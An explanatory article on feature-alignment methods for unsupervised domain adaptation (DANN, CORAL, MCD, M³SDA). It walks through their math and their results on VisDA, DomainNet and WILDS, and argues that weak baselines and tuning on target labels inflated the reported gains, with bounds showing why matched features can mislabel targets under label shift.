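# How feature alignment methods have performed on realistic distribution shifts and on pretrained models

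## The problem, the methods and the benchmarks

Feature alignment is a family of techniques for adapting a machine-learning model to data that differ from its training data. The developer has labelled examples from one setting and only unlabelled examples from the other. During training, an extra penalty pushes the network's features, its internal representation of the data, towards the same statistical distribution in both settings, in the hope that a classifier fitted to the labelled features will also work on the unlabelled ones. Most of the well-known versions date from 2014 to 2020 and come from image recognition, where researchers tested them on digits, office objects, sketches and computer renderings. Hospitals and conservation projects face messier versions of the same problem, and they can now start from large pretrained networks whose features may already be fairly similar across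 settings. A useful evaluation therefore measures how much alignment improves on an ordinary model tuned with the same care.

### One classifier, several hospitals

In the Camelyon17 task, a classifier predicts whether a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour. It is trained on patches that pathologists at three hospitals have labelled, then applied to slides from another hospital. Those slides look different because hospitals differ in how they stain tissue, how they capture images and which patients they see. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes this version of the task in its collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, and cites earlier work that attributes most of the variation in such slides to staining. Labelling patches from the new hospital would take an expert's time. Unlabelled slides are easier to get because hospitals accumulate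 them in normal operation, as *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) notes.

The labelled hospitals are the source domain and the new hospital is the target domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), an algorithm trains on $n$ labelled pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from the source distribution and $n'$ unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. The goal is a classifier $\eta$ with low target risk, $R_T(\eta) = \Pr(\eta(x) \neq y)$ on target data.

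The obvious alternative is to ignore the target slides and train the model to minimise average loss on the labelled source examples. This is ordinary supervised training, also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), and UDA papers usually call it "source-only". With either approach, the model starts from a backbone, the pretrained network that turns an input into features. In the early work, the backbone was nearly always pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

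Domain generalization is a related problem in which the training data come from one or more source domains and none come from the target. Alignment methods used there can only align the source domains, such as different hospitals, with each other. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same penalty would perform if it could use target data.

### DANN

The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, grew out of *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and got its full treatment from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It has three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector, a label predictor turns the vector into a class, and a domain classifier estimates from the same vector whether the image came from the source or the target. With parameters $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the three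 parts, the objective is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}L_y^i(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}L_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)+\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i\in T}L_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)\right)$$

Here $L_y$ is the label loss, which can be computed only on source patches, $L_d$ is the domain classifier's loss on patches from both sides, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the domain loss. Training is a min-max game in which the feature extractor and label predictor minimise $E$ while the domain classifier maximises it. Because the domain loss has a minus sign in $E$, the domain classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart while the feature extractor learns features that make this harder. Ideally, training produces features from which the label predictor still classifies source patches well and the domain classifier does no better than chance.

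Ganin's team implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can train all three parts at once. Without the flip, training would make the features of the two domains more distinct, because that lowers the domain loss.

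In the hospital example, the new site's stain is purpler, so the domain classifier can identify the hospital from the colour. The reversed gradient then trains the extractor to stop encoding colour. This doesn't make tumour detection worse if colour is unrelated to whether the tissue contains a tumour.

Ganin and colleagues illustrated the mechanism on a toy problem. The source was two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class. The target was a new, unlabeled sample of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but misclassified part of the target, while DANN separated the classes in both. The problem is easy because the two classes are equally common in both domains and the rotation is modest, so the result shows that adversarial training can work but gives little evidence of how often it will.

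### CORAL

Correlation alignment, CORAL, does without the game. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compared the covariance matrices of the source and target features directly. A covariance matrix has each feature's variance on its diagonal and, elsewhere, a measure of how each pair of features varies together. For $d$ features, with source covariance $C_S$ and target covariance $C_T$, the loss is

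$$\ell_{CORAL}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

where the squared Frobenius norm is simply the sum of the squared entries.

In an example with two features, both have variance 1 in the source and are uncorrelated, so $C_S = \mathrm{diag}(1,1)$. In the target the first feature has variance 4 and nothing else changes, so $C_T = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The difference $C_S - C_T$ is $\mathrm{diag}(-3,0)$, and its squared norm is 9. With $d=2$ the divisor $4d^2$ is 16, so the loss is 9/16 = 0.5625. A gradient step on this loss spreads the source features away from their mean along the first axis and pulls the target features towards theirs. The variance along the second axis already matches, so it adds nothing to the loss.

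The full objective adds this loss, times a weight $\lambda$, to the ordinary classification loss. Both are needed. With the CORAL loss alone, a network could map every image to the same point, which would make the loss zero and the features useless. Sun and Saenko chose $\lambda$ so that the two losses were roughly equal at the end of training, and computed the covariances on each batch.

The formula is sensitive to scale. Doubling every feature multiplies all covariances by four, so the loss in the example rises sixteenfold, to 9. A value of $\lambda$ that suits one backbone may therefore be far off for another. The formula also compares only covariances, so the loss would be zero if the target features had the same covariance as the source features but a different mean. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method may not preserve higher-order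 structure in the data. Sagawa and colleagues used a version that also penalises differences between the means, so "CORAL" does not always refer to exactly the same loss.

### The bound behind the methods

The theoretical case for alignment comes from a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006 and that Ganin and colleagues took as their starting point. Leaving out the terms that shrink as the samples grow, it reads

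$$R_T(\eta)\le R_S(\eta)+\hat d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)+\beta$$

Target error is at most the sum of source error, a divergence between the source and target inputs, and the best joint error $\beta$. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of the chosen type can reach.

One can approximate the divergence by training a classifier to separate source from target examples, measuring its error rate $\epsilon$ on held-out data, and computing $2(1-2\epsilon)$. The result is 2 if the classifier separates the domains perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. DANN's domain classifier serves as a proxy for this quantity, but the guarantee applies to DANN only if that classifier is at least as flexible as the label predictor.

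In a hypothetical example, source error is 0.05 and the domain classifier errs on 10% of patches. The divergence is then 1.6, so the bound on target error exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since no error rate can be higher than 1. If alignment raises the domain classifier's error to 48%, the divergence drops to 0.08. The bound is then 0.15 if the best joint error is 0.02, which would be useful, but 0.53 if the best joint error is 0.40, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing on a balanced two-class task.

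Ordinary training lowers the source-error term, and alignment lowers the divergence term. Neither controls the best joint error, which nobody can compute without target labels, so matched features do not by themselves make the bound small. The two cases in the example would look identical in the training losses. Matching feature statistics instead of using a domain classifier does not remove this problem. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, derived a version of the bound for methods that match means, variances and higher moments, and it also includes a best-joint-error term.

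### Later methods

DANN and CORAL had many successors. Six of them recur in the results:

- ADDA (adversarial discriminative domain adaptation) trains a source network first, then trains a separate target network until a domain classifier cannot tell its features from the source network's.
- MCD (maximum classifier discrepancy) trains two classifiers on the source, pushes them to disagree as much as possible on target examples, then adjusts the features to shrink the disagreement, and repeats.
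- CDAN (conditional domain adversarial network) gives DANN's domain classifier the predicted class along with the features, so that alignment takes account of class.
- MDD (margin disparity discrepancy) also works through disagreement between classifiers, with a margin-based measure that comes with its own error bound.
- AFN (adaptive feature norm) adjusts only the lengths of the feature vectors, pushing both domains towards larger norms.
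- MCC (minimum class confusion) penalises target predictions that hover between classes.

MCC is a UDA method but not a feature alignment method. Its loss depends only on how the classifier's target predictions are spread over the classes, and no term matches source features to target features. A good MCC score is therefore evidence for using unlabelled target data but little evidence about alignment.

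### VisDA and DomainNet

*VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017) is a benchmark for a single large shift, from computer renderings to photographs. The classification part has 12 classes, including aeroplane, bicycle, horse, knife and truck. The source domain has 152,397 images rendered from 1,907 three-dimensional models, at twenty camera angles and with four light directions. The validation target, used for tuning, has 55,388 objects cropped from the COCO photograph collection. The test target has 72,372 crops from YouTube frames, which have much lower resolution. The source and target domains share the same classes but differ in texture, lighting and background.

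The organisers deliberately used separate targets for tuning and testing. They complained that researchers often tuned their methods on the labelled test set, which requires the labels that UDA is supposed to do without. With separate targets, a method tuned too closely to the COCO crops may do worse on the YouTube frames.

DomainNet, which Peng and Huang's team introduced with their moment-matching method, is broader. It has 345 classes in each of six visual styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. The team collected five of the styles by typing a class name and a style name into image search engines, and 20 annotators spent around 2,500 hours filtering 1.2 million downloads down to 423,500 images. The quick drawings came from players of an online drawing game, 500 per class. Using each style as the source and every other style as the target gives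 30 combinations.

Sources disagree on the total number of images. The original paper gives 569,010 in one place and component figures that sum to 596,000 in another. *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023) gives 586,575 for the version in DomainBed, a widely used test suite for domain generalization. About 586,000 is a reasonable figure to use.

The intended shift in DomainNet is visual style, which differs greatly between, for example, photographs and quick drawings. The domains probably also differ in how common each class is (label shift), since the quick drawings have exactly 500 images per class, while the counts in other domains depend on what the search engines returned and the annotators kept. DomainNet was used for the 2019 VisDA challenge, according to *VisDA-2021 Competition Universal Domain Adaptation to Improve Performance on Out-of-Distribution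 Data* (2021). It is still in use, and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on it, with ERM as one of the baselines.

### WILDS

Few people need to deploy a photograph classifier on doodles. Koh and colleagues argued that shifts of this constructed kind are good for controlled experiments but do not generally resemble the ones that deployed models run into. They worked with specialists in each field to choose datasets in which the shift is realistic and visibly hurts a standard model. The 2021 update by Sagawa and colleagues, often called WILDS 2.0, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and so made UDA experiments possible. The datasets that matter most for alignment are these:

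| Dataset | Task | What changes between source and target | Unlabelled data in the 2021 experiments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue in a slide patch | Hospital: staining, image capture, patients | 600,030 patches from the target hospital | Average accuracy |
| iWildCam | Which of 182 species a camera trap photographed | Camera: angle, light, background, species frequencies | 819,120 photographs from other cameras | Macro F1, which weights rare species equally |
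| FMoW | One of 62 building or land-use types in a satellite image | Year (before 2013 against 2016 and later), with regions unevenly represented | 173,208 target images | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Asset wealth of an area from a satellite image | Country | 55,275 images from target countries | Correlation, the lower of urban and rural |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of 128 biochemical assays for a molecule | Scaffold, the molecule's structural family | 517,048 target molecules | Average precision |
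| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | Reviewer | 268,761 reviews by target reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

The other four cover wheat heads in field photographs from different countries, toxic comments that mention different demographic groups, cell images from different laboratory batches, and code completion across repositories. The last two have no added unlabelled data.

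These shifts differ considerably. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches at every hospital, so there is no label shift. The hospitals differ mostly in the appearance of their images, which is about as favourable to alignment as real data get. The camera traps in iWildCam are far less favourable, because an animal that is common at one camera may never pass another, so species frequencies change along with the scenery. The iWildCam experiments also lack unlabelled images from the target cameras, so methods align the source with a third set of cameras, and the benefit may not carry over to the target. In PovertyMap the output is a number instead of a class, which rules out some UDA methods. The Amazon score depends on the reviewers for whom a model performs badly, so a method could improve average performance without changing the score.

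### What counts as a fair baseline

The benefit of alignment on any of these benchmarks is measured against a model trained with ERM, so it depends on how much effort went into that baseline. Strong ERM means ERM with the same backbone, data augmentation and tuning effort as the alignment method it is compared with.

The choice of backbone can outweigh every other difference between experiments. In their single-source tests on DomainNet, Peng and colleagues kept each method's original settings, so DANN ran on AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, while ADDA and MCD ran on the much deeper ResNet-101. The gap between DANN and MCD in those results therefore partly reflects the gap between their backbones. In the same paper, models trained directly on target labels averaged 58.0% accuracy with AlexNet and 65.1% with ResNet-152. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training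 for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, later found that a modern backbone on its own beat the best published adaptation results. Evaluating a new alignment method on a new backbone therefore requires an ERM baseline on the same backbone.

Data augmentation randomly changes the training images without changing their labels, for example by shifting colours or blanking out squares. On pathology slides, random colour changes imitate differences in staining, which alignment is also meant to remove. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, augmentation alone raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%. If they had augmented only the alignment methods, that gain would have looked like an effect of alignment.

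Tuning is harder to equalise because an alignment method has every setting ERM has, plus at least the weight $\lambda$ and often a domain classifier with settings of its own. More settings usually mean more trial runs, and the best of fifty runs will tend to beat the best of five even if the method does nothing. In UDA, the best run is also supposed to be chosen without target labels, but many papers used them anyway. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists groups that tuned on some or all of the target labels and suggests treating such results as an upper bound on what the method could do. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) reviewed the validation procedures in the original papers and found that many were unrealistic or impossible to reproduce and had made the methods look better than they were.

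How runs are selected may matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021), a large-scale comparison, found smaller gaps between UDA algorithms than people had thought, even when target labels were used to pick the best run. The accuracy lost by picking without those labels was much larger than the gaps. For domain generalization, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced DomainBed, reran the competing methods under equal conditions and found that none improved on ERM's average by more than one point.

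The WILDS 2.0 experiments come close to the standard for a comparison with strong ERM. Every method used the default model for its dataset, the same labelled data and, apart from ERM, the same unlabelled data. All image classification and regression runs, including ERM, used the same augmentation. Each method had its own random search over settings on each dataset, and the best settings were chosen using a labelled validation set from yet another domain, which was a fifth hospital in the tumour case. A developer whose labels all come from one hospital would have no such validation set, so the conditions for tuning were somewhat better here than some users will have.

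## First results on VisDA and DomainNet, 2015 to 2021

When VisDA appeared in 2017, feature alignment already had a good record on small benchmarks. Newer methods kept beating older ones, and all of them beat training on source labels alone. One such benchmark, Office-31, has photographs of 31 kinds of office object from an online shop, a good camera and a webcam. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017), which introduced CDAN, reports average accuracies there of 70.1% for an AlexNet trained only on source labels, 74.3% for DANN, 74.7% for ADDA and 77.0% for CDAN. Results on digits were better still. In a test with four source datasets and a fifth as the target, Peng and colleagues measured 77.7% for source-only training, 82.0% for DANN and 86.1% for MCD.

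### Large gains on VisDA-2017

VisDA was a much bigger test, and at first it strengthened the case for feature alignment. In the VisDA paper, Peng and colleagues ran two alignment baselines on AlexNet, Deep CORAL and the Deep Adaptation Network (DAN). DAN uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average source and target features after a kernel function has mapped both into a richer space. They also ran JMMD, a variant that compares the outputs of several layers jointly, on the far deeper ResNeXt-152.

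*Generate To Adapt* (2017) added results for an adversarial method that uses an image generator to align the domains. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after adaptation, and includes the top three entries in the 2017 challenge.

| Method | Backbone | COCO crops (validation) | YouTube frames (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CORAL | AlexNet | 28.1 → 45.5 | 30.8 → 45.3 |
| DAN | AlexNet | 28.1 → 51.6 | 30.8 → 49.8 |
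| JMMD | ResNeXt-152 | 41.2 → 64.5 | 38.6 → 58.4 |
| Generate To Adapt | ResNet-152 | 44.5 → 77.1 | 40.9 → 72.3 |
| Challenge winner: self-ensembling | ResNet-152 | | 45.3 → 92.8 |
| Second place: MMD-type alignment and other techniques | Team's own | | 64.3 → 87.7 |
| Third place: MMD-type alignment and other techniques | Team's own | | 63.2 → 85.4 |

The alignment baselines gained between 14 and 33 points. Alignment also helped more than using a deeper network. With *Generate To Adapt*'s method, the small ResNet-18 reached 63.1% on the COCO crops, while an unadapted ResNet-152 reached 44.5%. In 2017, these results were good reason to think that alignment worked.

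Accuracy fell on some classes even when the average rose. DAN raised AlexNet's accuracy on bicycles in the COCO crops from 3.7% to 47.4%, but lowered its accuracy on cars from 52.2% to 31.9%. Accuracy on cars also fell on the YouTube frames and with Deep CORAL. A source-only model that labels too many vehicles as cars will score well on cars and badly on trucks, so part of the drop may come from correcting that bias. The drop would still be a problem for a user who mainly needs to find cars.

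The winning entry had no loss term that aligned source features with target features. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017) describes the method, which trains a student network on the labelled renderings and keeps a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. A second loss penalises the squared difference between the two networks' predictions on images from both domains, under random noise and augmentation. The entry scored 92.8%, close to the 93.4% that a ResNeXt-152 reached after training on labelled YouTube frames. That score came from combining the predictions of five networks, so a single network would probably have scored a little lower.

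The second and third teams used MMD and JMMD, along with other techniques. Their gains of 23.4 and 22.2 points were about half the winner's 47.5, but their source-only models were almost 20 points better than the winner's. On the YouTube frames, the source-only scores in the table range from 30.8% to 64.3%, a wider spread than any of the alignment gains. Some of the spread comes from comparing AlexNet with deeper networks, and some from what each team did to its baseline. A method's gain on VisDA therefore depended heavily on its source-only score.

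JMMD's accuracy also depended on when training stopped. The organisers found that it varied drastically during training. Without labels for the test images, they couldn't tell when to stop, so they cautiously chose the first peak in the loss, after about 4,000 iterations. That gave the 58.4% in the table. They guessed that the same model could reach around 80% if they checked scores against the test server and combined the best runs, as some teams had done. If they were right, access to test scores, with some ensembling, could raise accuracy about as much as JMMD itself did.

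### Making alignment aware of classes

Researchers who saw weaknesses in DANN mostly tried to improve the alignment. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, pointed out that DANN's domain classifier is trained without regard to the boundaries between classes. The feature extractor can therefore meet its alignment objective by placing target examples in the right general region but close to a boundary, where the label predictor is likely to misclassify them. They also thought it unrealistic to match the source and target distributions completely, because each domain has its own characteristics.

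MCD therefore relies on disagreement between two label classifiers. Their discrepancy on a target image is the absolute difference between the probabilities they give each class, averaged over the classes. If one classifier gives three classes the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the discrepancy is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.4. A large discrepancy suggests that the image lies far from any source example, and the feature extractor learns to bring such images closer. However, the two classifiers can also agree on the wrong class.

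CDAN addresses the same weakness by giving the domain classifier the predicted class as an input. Both methods still rely on the assumption that matching features more closely improves accuracy on the target domain. The DomainNet benchmark tested this assumption on 345 classes.

### The DomainNet experiments

Peng and colleagues built DomainNet because the older benchmarks left little room for improvement, with published accuracies of around 90% on Office and 99% on digits. They used 70% of the images in each of the six styles for training and 30% for testing, and ran 714 experiments, which took more than 21,440 GPU-hours.

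Their own method, M³SDA, is for several sources at once. It aligns each source with the target, and also the sources with each other. For $N$ sources with features $X_i$ and a target with features $X_T$, the penalty is

$$MD^2=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mathbb{E}(X_i^k)-\mathbb{E}(X_T^k)\rVert_2+\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\lVert \mathbb{E}(X_i^k)-\mathbb{E}(X_j^k)\rVert_2\right)$$

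The $k=1$ terms compare averages, and the $k=2$ terms compare averages of squares. Suppose there is one feature, with variance 1 everywhere and means of 0 and 1 in the two sources and 2 in the target. The averages of squares are then 1, 2 and 5. For $k=1$, the sources are on average 1.5 from the target and 1 from each other. For $k=2$, these distances are 3.5 and 1. The penalty is the sum of the four distances, 7, and training lowers it by moving all three domains closer together. The full objective is the classification losses plus 0.5 times this penalty.

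Each source has its own classifier, and the final prediction is a weighted average of their outputs, with more weight given to sources that transferred well without adaptation. Plain M³SDA assumes that matching the features will also match the relation between features and labels. The team acknowledged that this might not hold, so a second version, M³SDA-β, gives each source two classifiers and adds MCD's steps.

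M³SDA-β averaged 42.6% accuracy over the six targets, with the other five styles as sources for each. The source-only model averaged 32.9%, so the published gain was 9.7 points. The gain was 1.5 points when the sources were aligned only with each other, and 6.8 points when they were aligned only with the target.

In the same paper, M³SDA-β reached only 6.3% accuracy with quick drawings as the target, compared with 13.3% for source-only training. When the team pooled the five sources into one, DAN, DANN, ADDA and two related methods all averaged slightly less than source-only training. Self-ensembling, the VisDA winner, averaged 16.1%.

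Peng's team called this negative transfer, meaning that adaptation leaves a model worse on the target than source-only training would. They tentatively attributed it to the number of classes. When they raised that number from 20 to 345 on several source-target pairs, every method got worse, at different rates, and self-ensembling went from the best with few classes to the worst with more than 150. The explanation is plausible, but any classifier loses accuracy with more classes, and the experiment doesn't show why some methods fell below source-only training.

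### Three averages and where they come from

The clearest sign of trouble for feature alignment is that ADDA and MCD scored below a source-only model in results that Kim and colleagues published in 2022. With ResNet-101 and a single source, the averages were 25.7% for ADDA, 27.9% for MCD and 33.0% for the source-only model. Kim and colleagues credit several earlier works for the scores they borrowed, but these three all come from the DomainNet paper, and the experiments behind them were not quite the same.

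The source-only figure is for a model trained on real photographs and tested on the other five styles. The ADDA and MCD figures come from a "single best" table, in which Peng's team reported the score from whichever source did best on each target's test images. For sketches, the best source was clipart. Kim's team also gives 30.8% for MCD on sketches where the original gives 33.8%, which looks like a copying error. Recomputing the averages from the scores for individual pairs gives the following.

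| Comparison, all with ResNet-101 | Source-only | ADDA | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed by Kim and colleagues | 33.0 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Photographs as source, five targets | 33.0 | 24.2 | 27.3 |
| Best source for each of the same five targets | 34.4 | 25.7 | 28.5 |
| Best source for each of all six targets | 37.8 | 28.4 | 32.2 |

The mismatch made the adaptation methods look slightly better than they were. In every matched comparison, MCD is 5 to 6 points worse than source-only training, and ADDA is about 9 points worse.

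The training runs used the same backbone, images and split, but Peng's team kept the learning rates and other settings from the original ADDA and MCD papers, and most benchmarks of that period had far fewer classes than DomainNet's 345. ADDA and MCD might have done better with new settings. The source-only figure is more reliable, because Kim's team trained its own ResNet-101 on the photographs and its scores average 32.9%. The three averages therefore show that these methods failed on DomainNet as people then ran them, but not that alignment cannot help there.

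This failure is easy to miss in the DomainNet paper. In the main results table, MCD's 32.2% is listed under a "single best" source-only score of 26.4%, which makes MCD look almost 6 points better. But four of the six scores that make up the 26.4% are identical to the best AlexNet scores elsewhere in the paper. The ResNet-101 baselines are in an appendix and average 37.8%.

The source-only baseline for M³SDA-β was probably a smaller network as well, because it got 38.1% on paintings when trained on all five sources, while a ResNet-101 trained on photographs alone got 49.4%. The gain of M³SDA-β shrinks from 9.7 points to 4.8 when the baseline is a ResNet-101 trained on the best single source, and a ResNet-101 trained on all five sources might reduce it further.

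In the single-source comparison, where all methods used AlexNet, alignment helped slightly. Average accuracy over the 30 pairs was 17.8% for source-only training, 19.1% for DANN and 19.7% for DAN.

### Tuning every method the same way

Musgrave and colleagues measured how much of the published progress remained when methods were compared under the same conditions. They began with 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. For each year, they took the source-target pair on which the best new methods had the largest average lead over a baseline. On Office-31, the lead over DANN grew from 1.2 points in 2017 to 15.7 in 2021. The lead over source-only training reached 26.5 points on Office-31 and 32.5 on Office-Home, which has 65 classes in four styles.

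They then reran methods from 20 papers on 19 source-target pairs: six from Office-31, twelve from Office-Home, and MNIST to MNIST-M, which puts handwritten digits on random backgrounds. Runs on the office datasets started from a ResNet-50 already fine-tuned on the source. All runs used the same optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule. For each method and pair, they tried 100 random settings, used target labels to pick the best, trained four more models with it and averaged the results of the five. They tested on a fifth of the target images, which they had held out of training.

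| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office-31 average | Office-Home average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.7 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| DANN | 93.8 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| CORAL | 69.6 | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| MMD | 72.4 | 85.1 | 65.0 |
| ADDA | 84.9 | 76.2 | 59.7 |
| MCD | 94.3 | 84.3 | 61.9 |
| CDAN | 88.1 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| MCC | 63.1 | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| MCC with DANN | 94.3 | 88.7 | 69.6 |

The largest lead over source-only training fell from 26.5 points to 16.4 on Office-31, and from 32.5 to 12.7 on Office-Home. The lead over DANN fell from 15.7 points to 5.6 on Office-31, and from 20.3 to 7.9 on Office-Home. Even these smaller leads come from the most favourable pairs. On average, DANN gained 5.4 points on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home, while CORAL gained 1.9 and 0.6. ADDA lost accuracy on both datasets, and MCD lost a little on Office-Home.

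DANN's gain on Office-Home was also very uneven. About two-thirds of it came from the three pairs with clipart as the target, where DANN gained 6.6 to 10.5 points. The average gain on the other nine pairs was 1.3 points, and DANN did worse than source-only training on two of them.

The best method without alignment was MCC, which acts only on the target predictions. Adding DANN to MCC gained 0.8 points on Office-31 and lost 0.2 on Office-Home, but raised the result on the digits from 63.1% to 94.3%. Alignment was extremely useful when only the background behind the digits changed, but it added very little on photographs and drawings of objects when a method already used the target images in another way.

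These experiments show that, on two of the most widely used benchmarks, much of the reported gap came from how people compared the methods. They did not include VisDA or DomainNet, and the shared optimizer and learning-rate schedule may have lowered some methods' results, so we cannot infer how much of the VisDA gains would remain under the same kind of comparison.

### Copied baselines and target labels

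The gaps grew partly because researchers copied baseline scores from earlier papers. Musgrave and colleagues found that researchers seldom reimplemented the older methods, so DANN could look worse by comparison every year because nobody had rerun it with current training practices.

Kim and colleagues report both a copied source-only baseline and their own for Office-Home. With photographs as the source, the copied ResNet-50 scores average 51.7% for source-only training and 63.9% for DANN, an apparent gain of 12 points. When they trained a source-only ResNet-50 themselves, with a tuned learning rate and colour augmentation, it averaged 64.1%. DANN might also improve with the same care, so this doesn't prove that its gain is zero. But much of the published 12-point gain clearly reflects differences in ordinary training quality, and source-only accuracy can vary just as much between codebases.

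Many papers also used target labels to choose their settings. Of the 49 papers that Musgrave's team read, 35 had official code, and in 30 of those the code selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels. Only 11 of the 35 papers named a selection method. Six claimed to use a technique that needs no target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels.

Tuning with target labels favours adaptation methods over source-only training. An adversarial method whose accuracy swings during training gains a lot from being stopped at its most accurate point, and an extra loss weight gives the search another way to fit the target labels. Musgrave's team fine-tuned its source-only models using source data alone, so even the reduced gains in its table compare methods tuned with target labels to a baseline that didn't use them. DANN's average gain on Office-31 was 5.4 points,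 but when the team chose DANN's settings with techniques that need no labels, its accuracy fell by an average of 5.5 to 11.5 points, depending on the technique.

### Whether a generous protocol still ranks methods

A common defence of using target labels is that they help every method equally, so the better method should still score higher even if the absolute scores are too high. Researchers need some way to compare ideas, and a method's best possible score is worth knowing even if users can't reach it.

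Some of Musgrave and colleagues' results support this. The same five methods, including MCC, ranked highest on Office-31 and Office-Home, and ADDA was near the bottom on both. A ranking obtained with target labels does carry over between datasets this similar.

The ranking of methods carried over much less well to a different kind of shift. MCC was one of the best methods on the office datasets and one of the worst on digits, while MCD was near the top on digits and below source-only training on Office-Home. The published ranking also did not always hold when the methods were tuned equally. CDAN led DANN by 2.7 points on Office-31 in its own paper but trailed it by 1.4 in the rerun, although the change of backbone may explain part of the reversal.

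The ranking of methods can also change without target labels, because some methods depend on them more than others. When the team chose settings using target labels, the adversarial method GVB beat another, DC, by 1.9 points on Office-31 and 3.8 on Office-Home. When they instead used deep embedded validation, which estimates target error by giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target, GVB lost 16.0 points on average and DC lost only 3.0. The losses varied a lot between pairs, so the exact order is uncertain, but the 13-point difference is much larger than GVB's original lead. Someone without target labels could easily have done better with DC.

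## Why matched features can carry wrong labels

Poor settings may explain some of the cases in which alignment fell below source-only training, but three papers in 2019 described a problem that better settings can't solve. A model can match the source and target features and make no errors on the source, yet still mislabel target examples. When this happens, the best joint error in the Ben-David bound rises while the other two terms fall.

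### Different class frequencies

Suppose that a fraction $\rho_S$ of source patches and $\rho_T$ of target patches contain tumour, and that alignment has made the two feature distributions identical. The classifier receives only the features, so it predicts "tumour" for the same fraction $q$ of patches in both domains. If the true fraction is $\rho$, at least $|q-\rho|$ of the predictions are wrong, because the predicted and true totals can't differ by more than the number of errors. Adding the errors in the two domains gives

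$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ |q-\rho_S|+|q-\rho_T|\ \ge\ |\rho_S-\rho_T|$$

If tumour prevalence is 50% at the source and 10% at the target, the source and target errors of any classifier on the matched features sum to at least 0.40. A classifier with no source errors labels half of the patches as tumour in each domain ($q = 0.5$), so at least 40% of target patches are normal tissue labelled as tumour. If $q$ is 0.3, the error is at least 0.20 in each domain. A model that labels every patch normal, and so detects no tumours, would have a target error of only 0.10.

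Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, proved the case with no source errors. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) has a parallel result for demographic groups, where at least one group's error is at least half the difference in base rates. Replacing $|\rho_S-\rho_T|$ with half the sum of the absolute differences in class frequency extends the argument to more than two classes.

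Real training rarely matches features exactly. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound for two classes that also covers partial alignment. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. To compute it, one averages the two distributions, takes the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that average (with base-2 logarithms), and takes the square root. With $Y$ for the true labels and $Z$ for the features, the bound is

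$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

provided that the labels differ at least as much as the features. The proof has three steps:

1. Passing features through a classifier cannot make two distributions more different, so the predicted labels in the two domains are at most $d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)$ apart.
2. Within each domain, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error.
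3. The distance from the true source labels to the true target labels is at most the sum of these three distances, so $\sqrt{R_S}+\sqrt{R_T}$ is at least the difference in the large brackets. Squaring gives the bound.

For prevalences of 50% and 10%, the label distance is 0.383. With perfectly matched features, the bound is 0.073, much weaker than the 0.40 from the direct argument. Zhao's team acknowledged that the bound is not always tight. The third step is more informative, because a model can make no errors in either domain only if the two domains' features stay at least 0.383 apart. DANN's domain loss pushes that distance towards zero.

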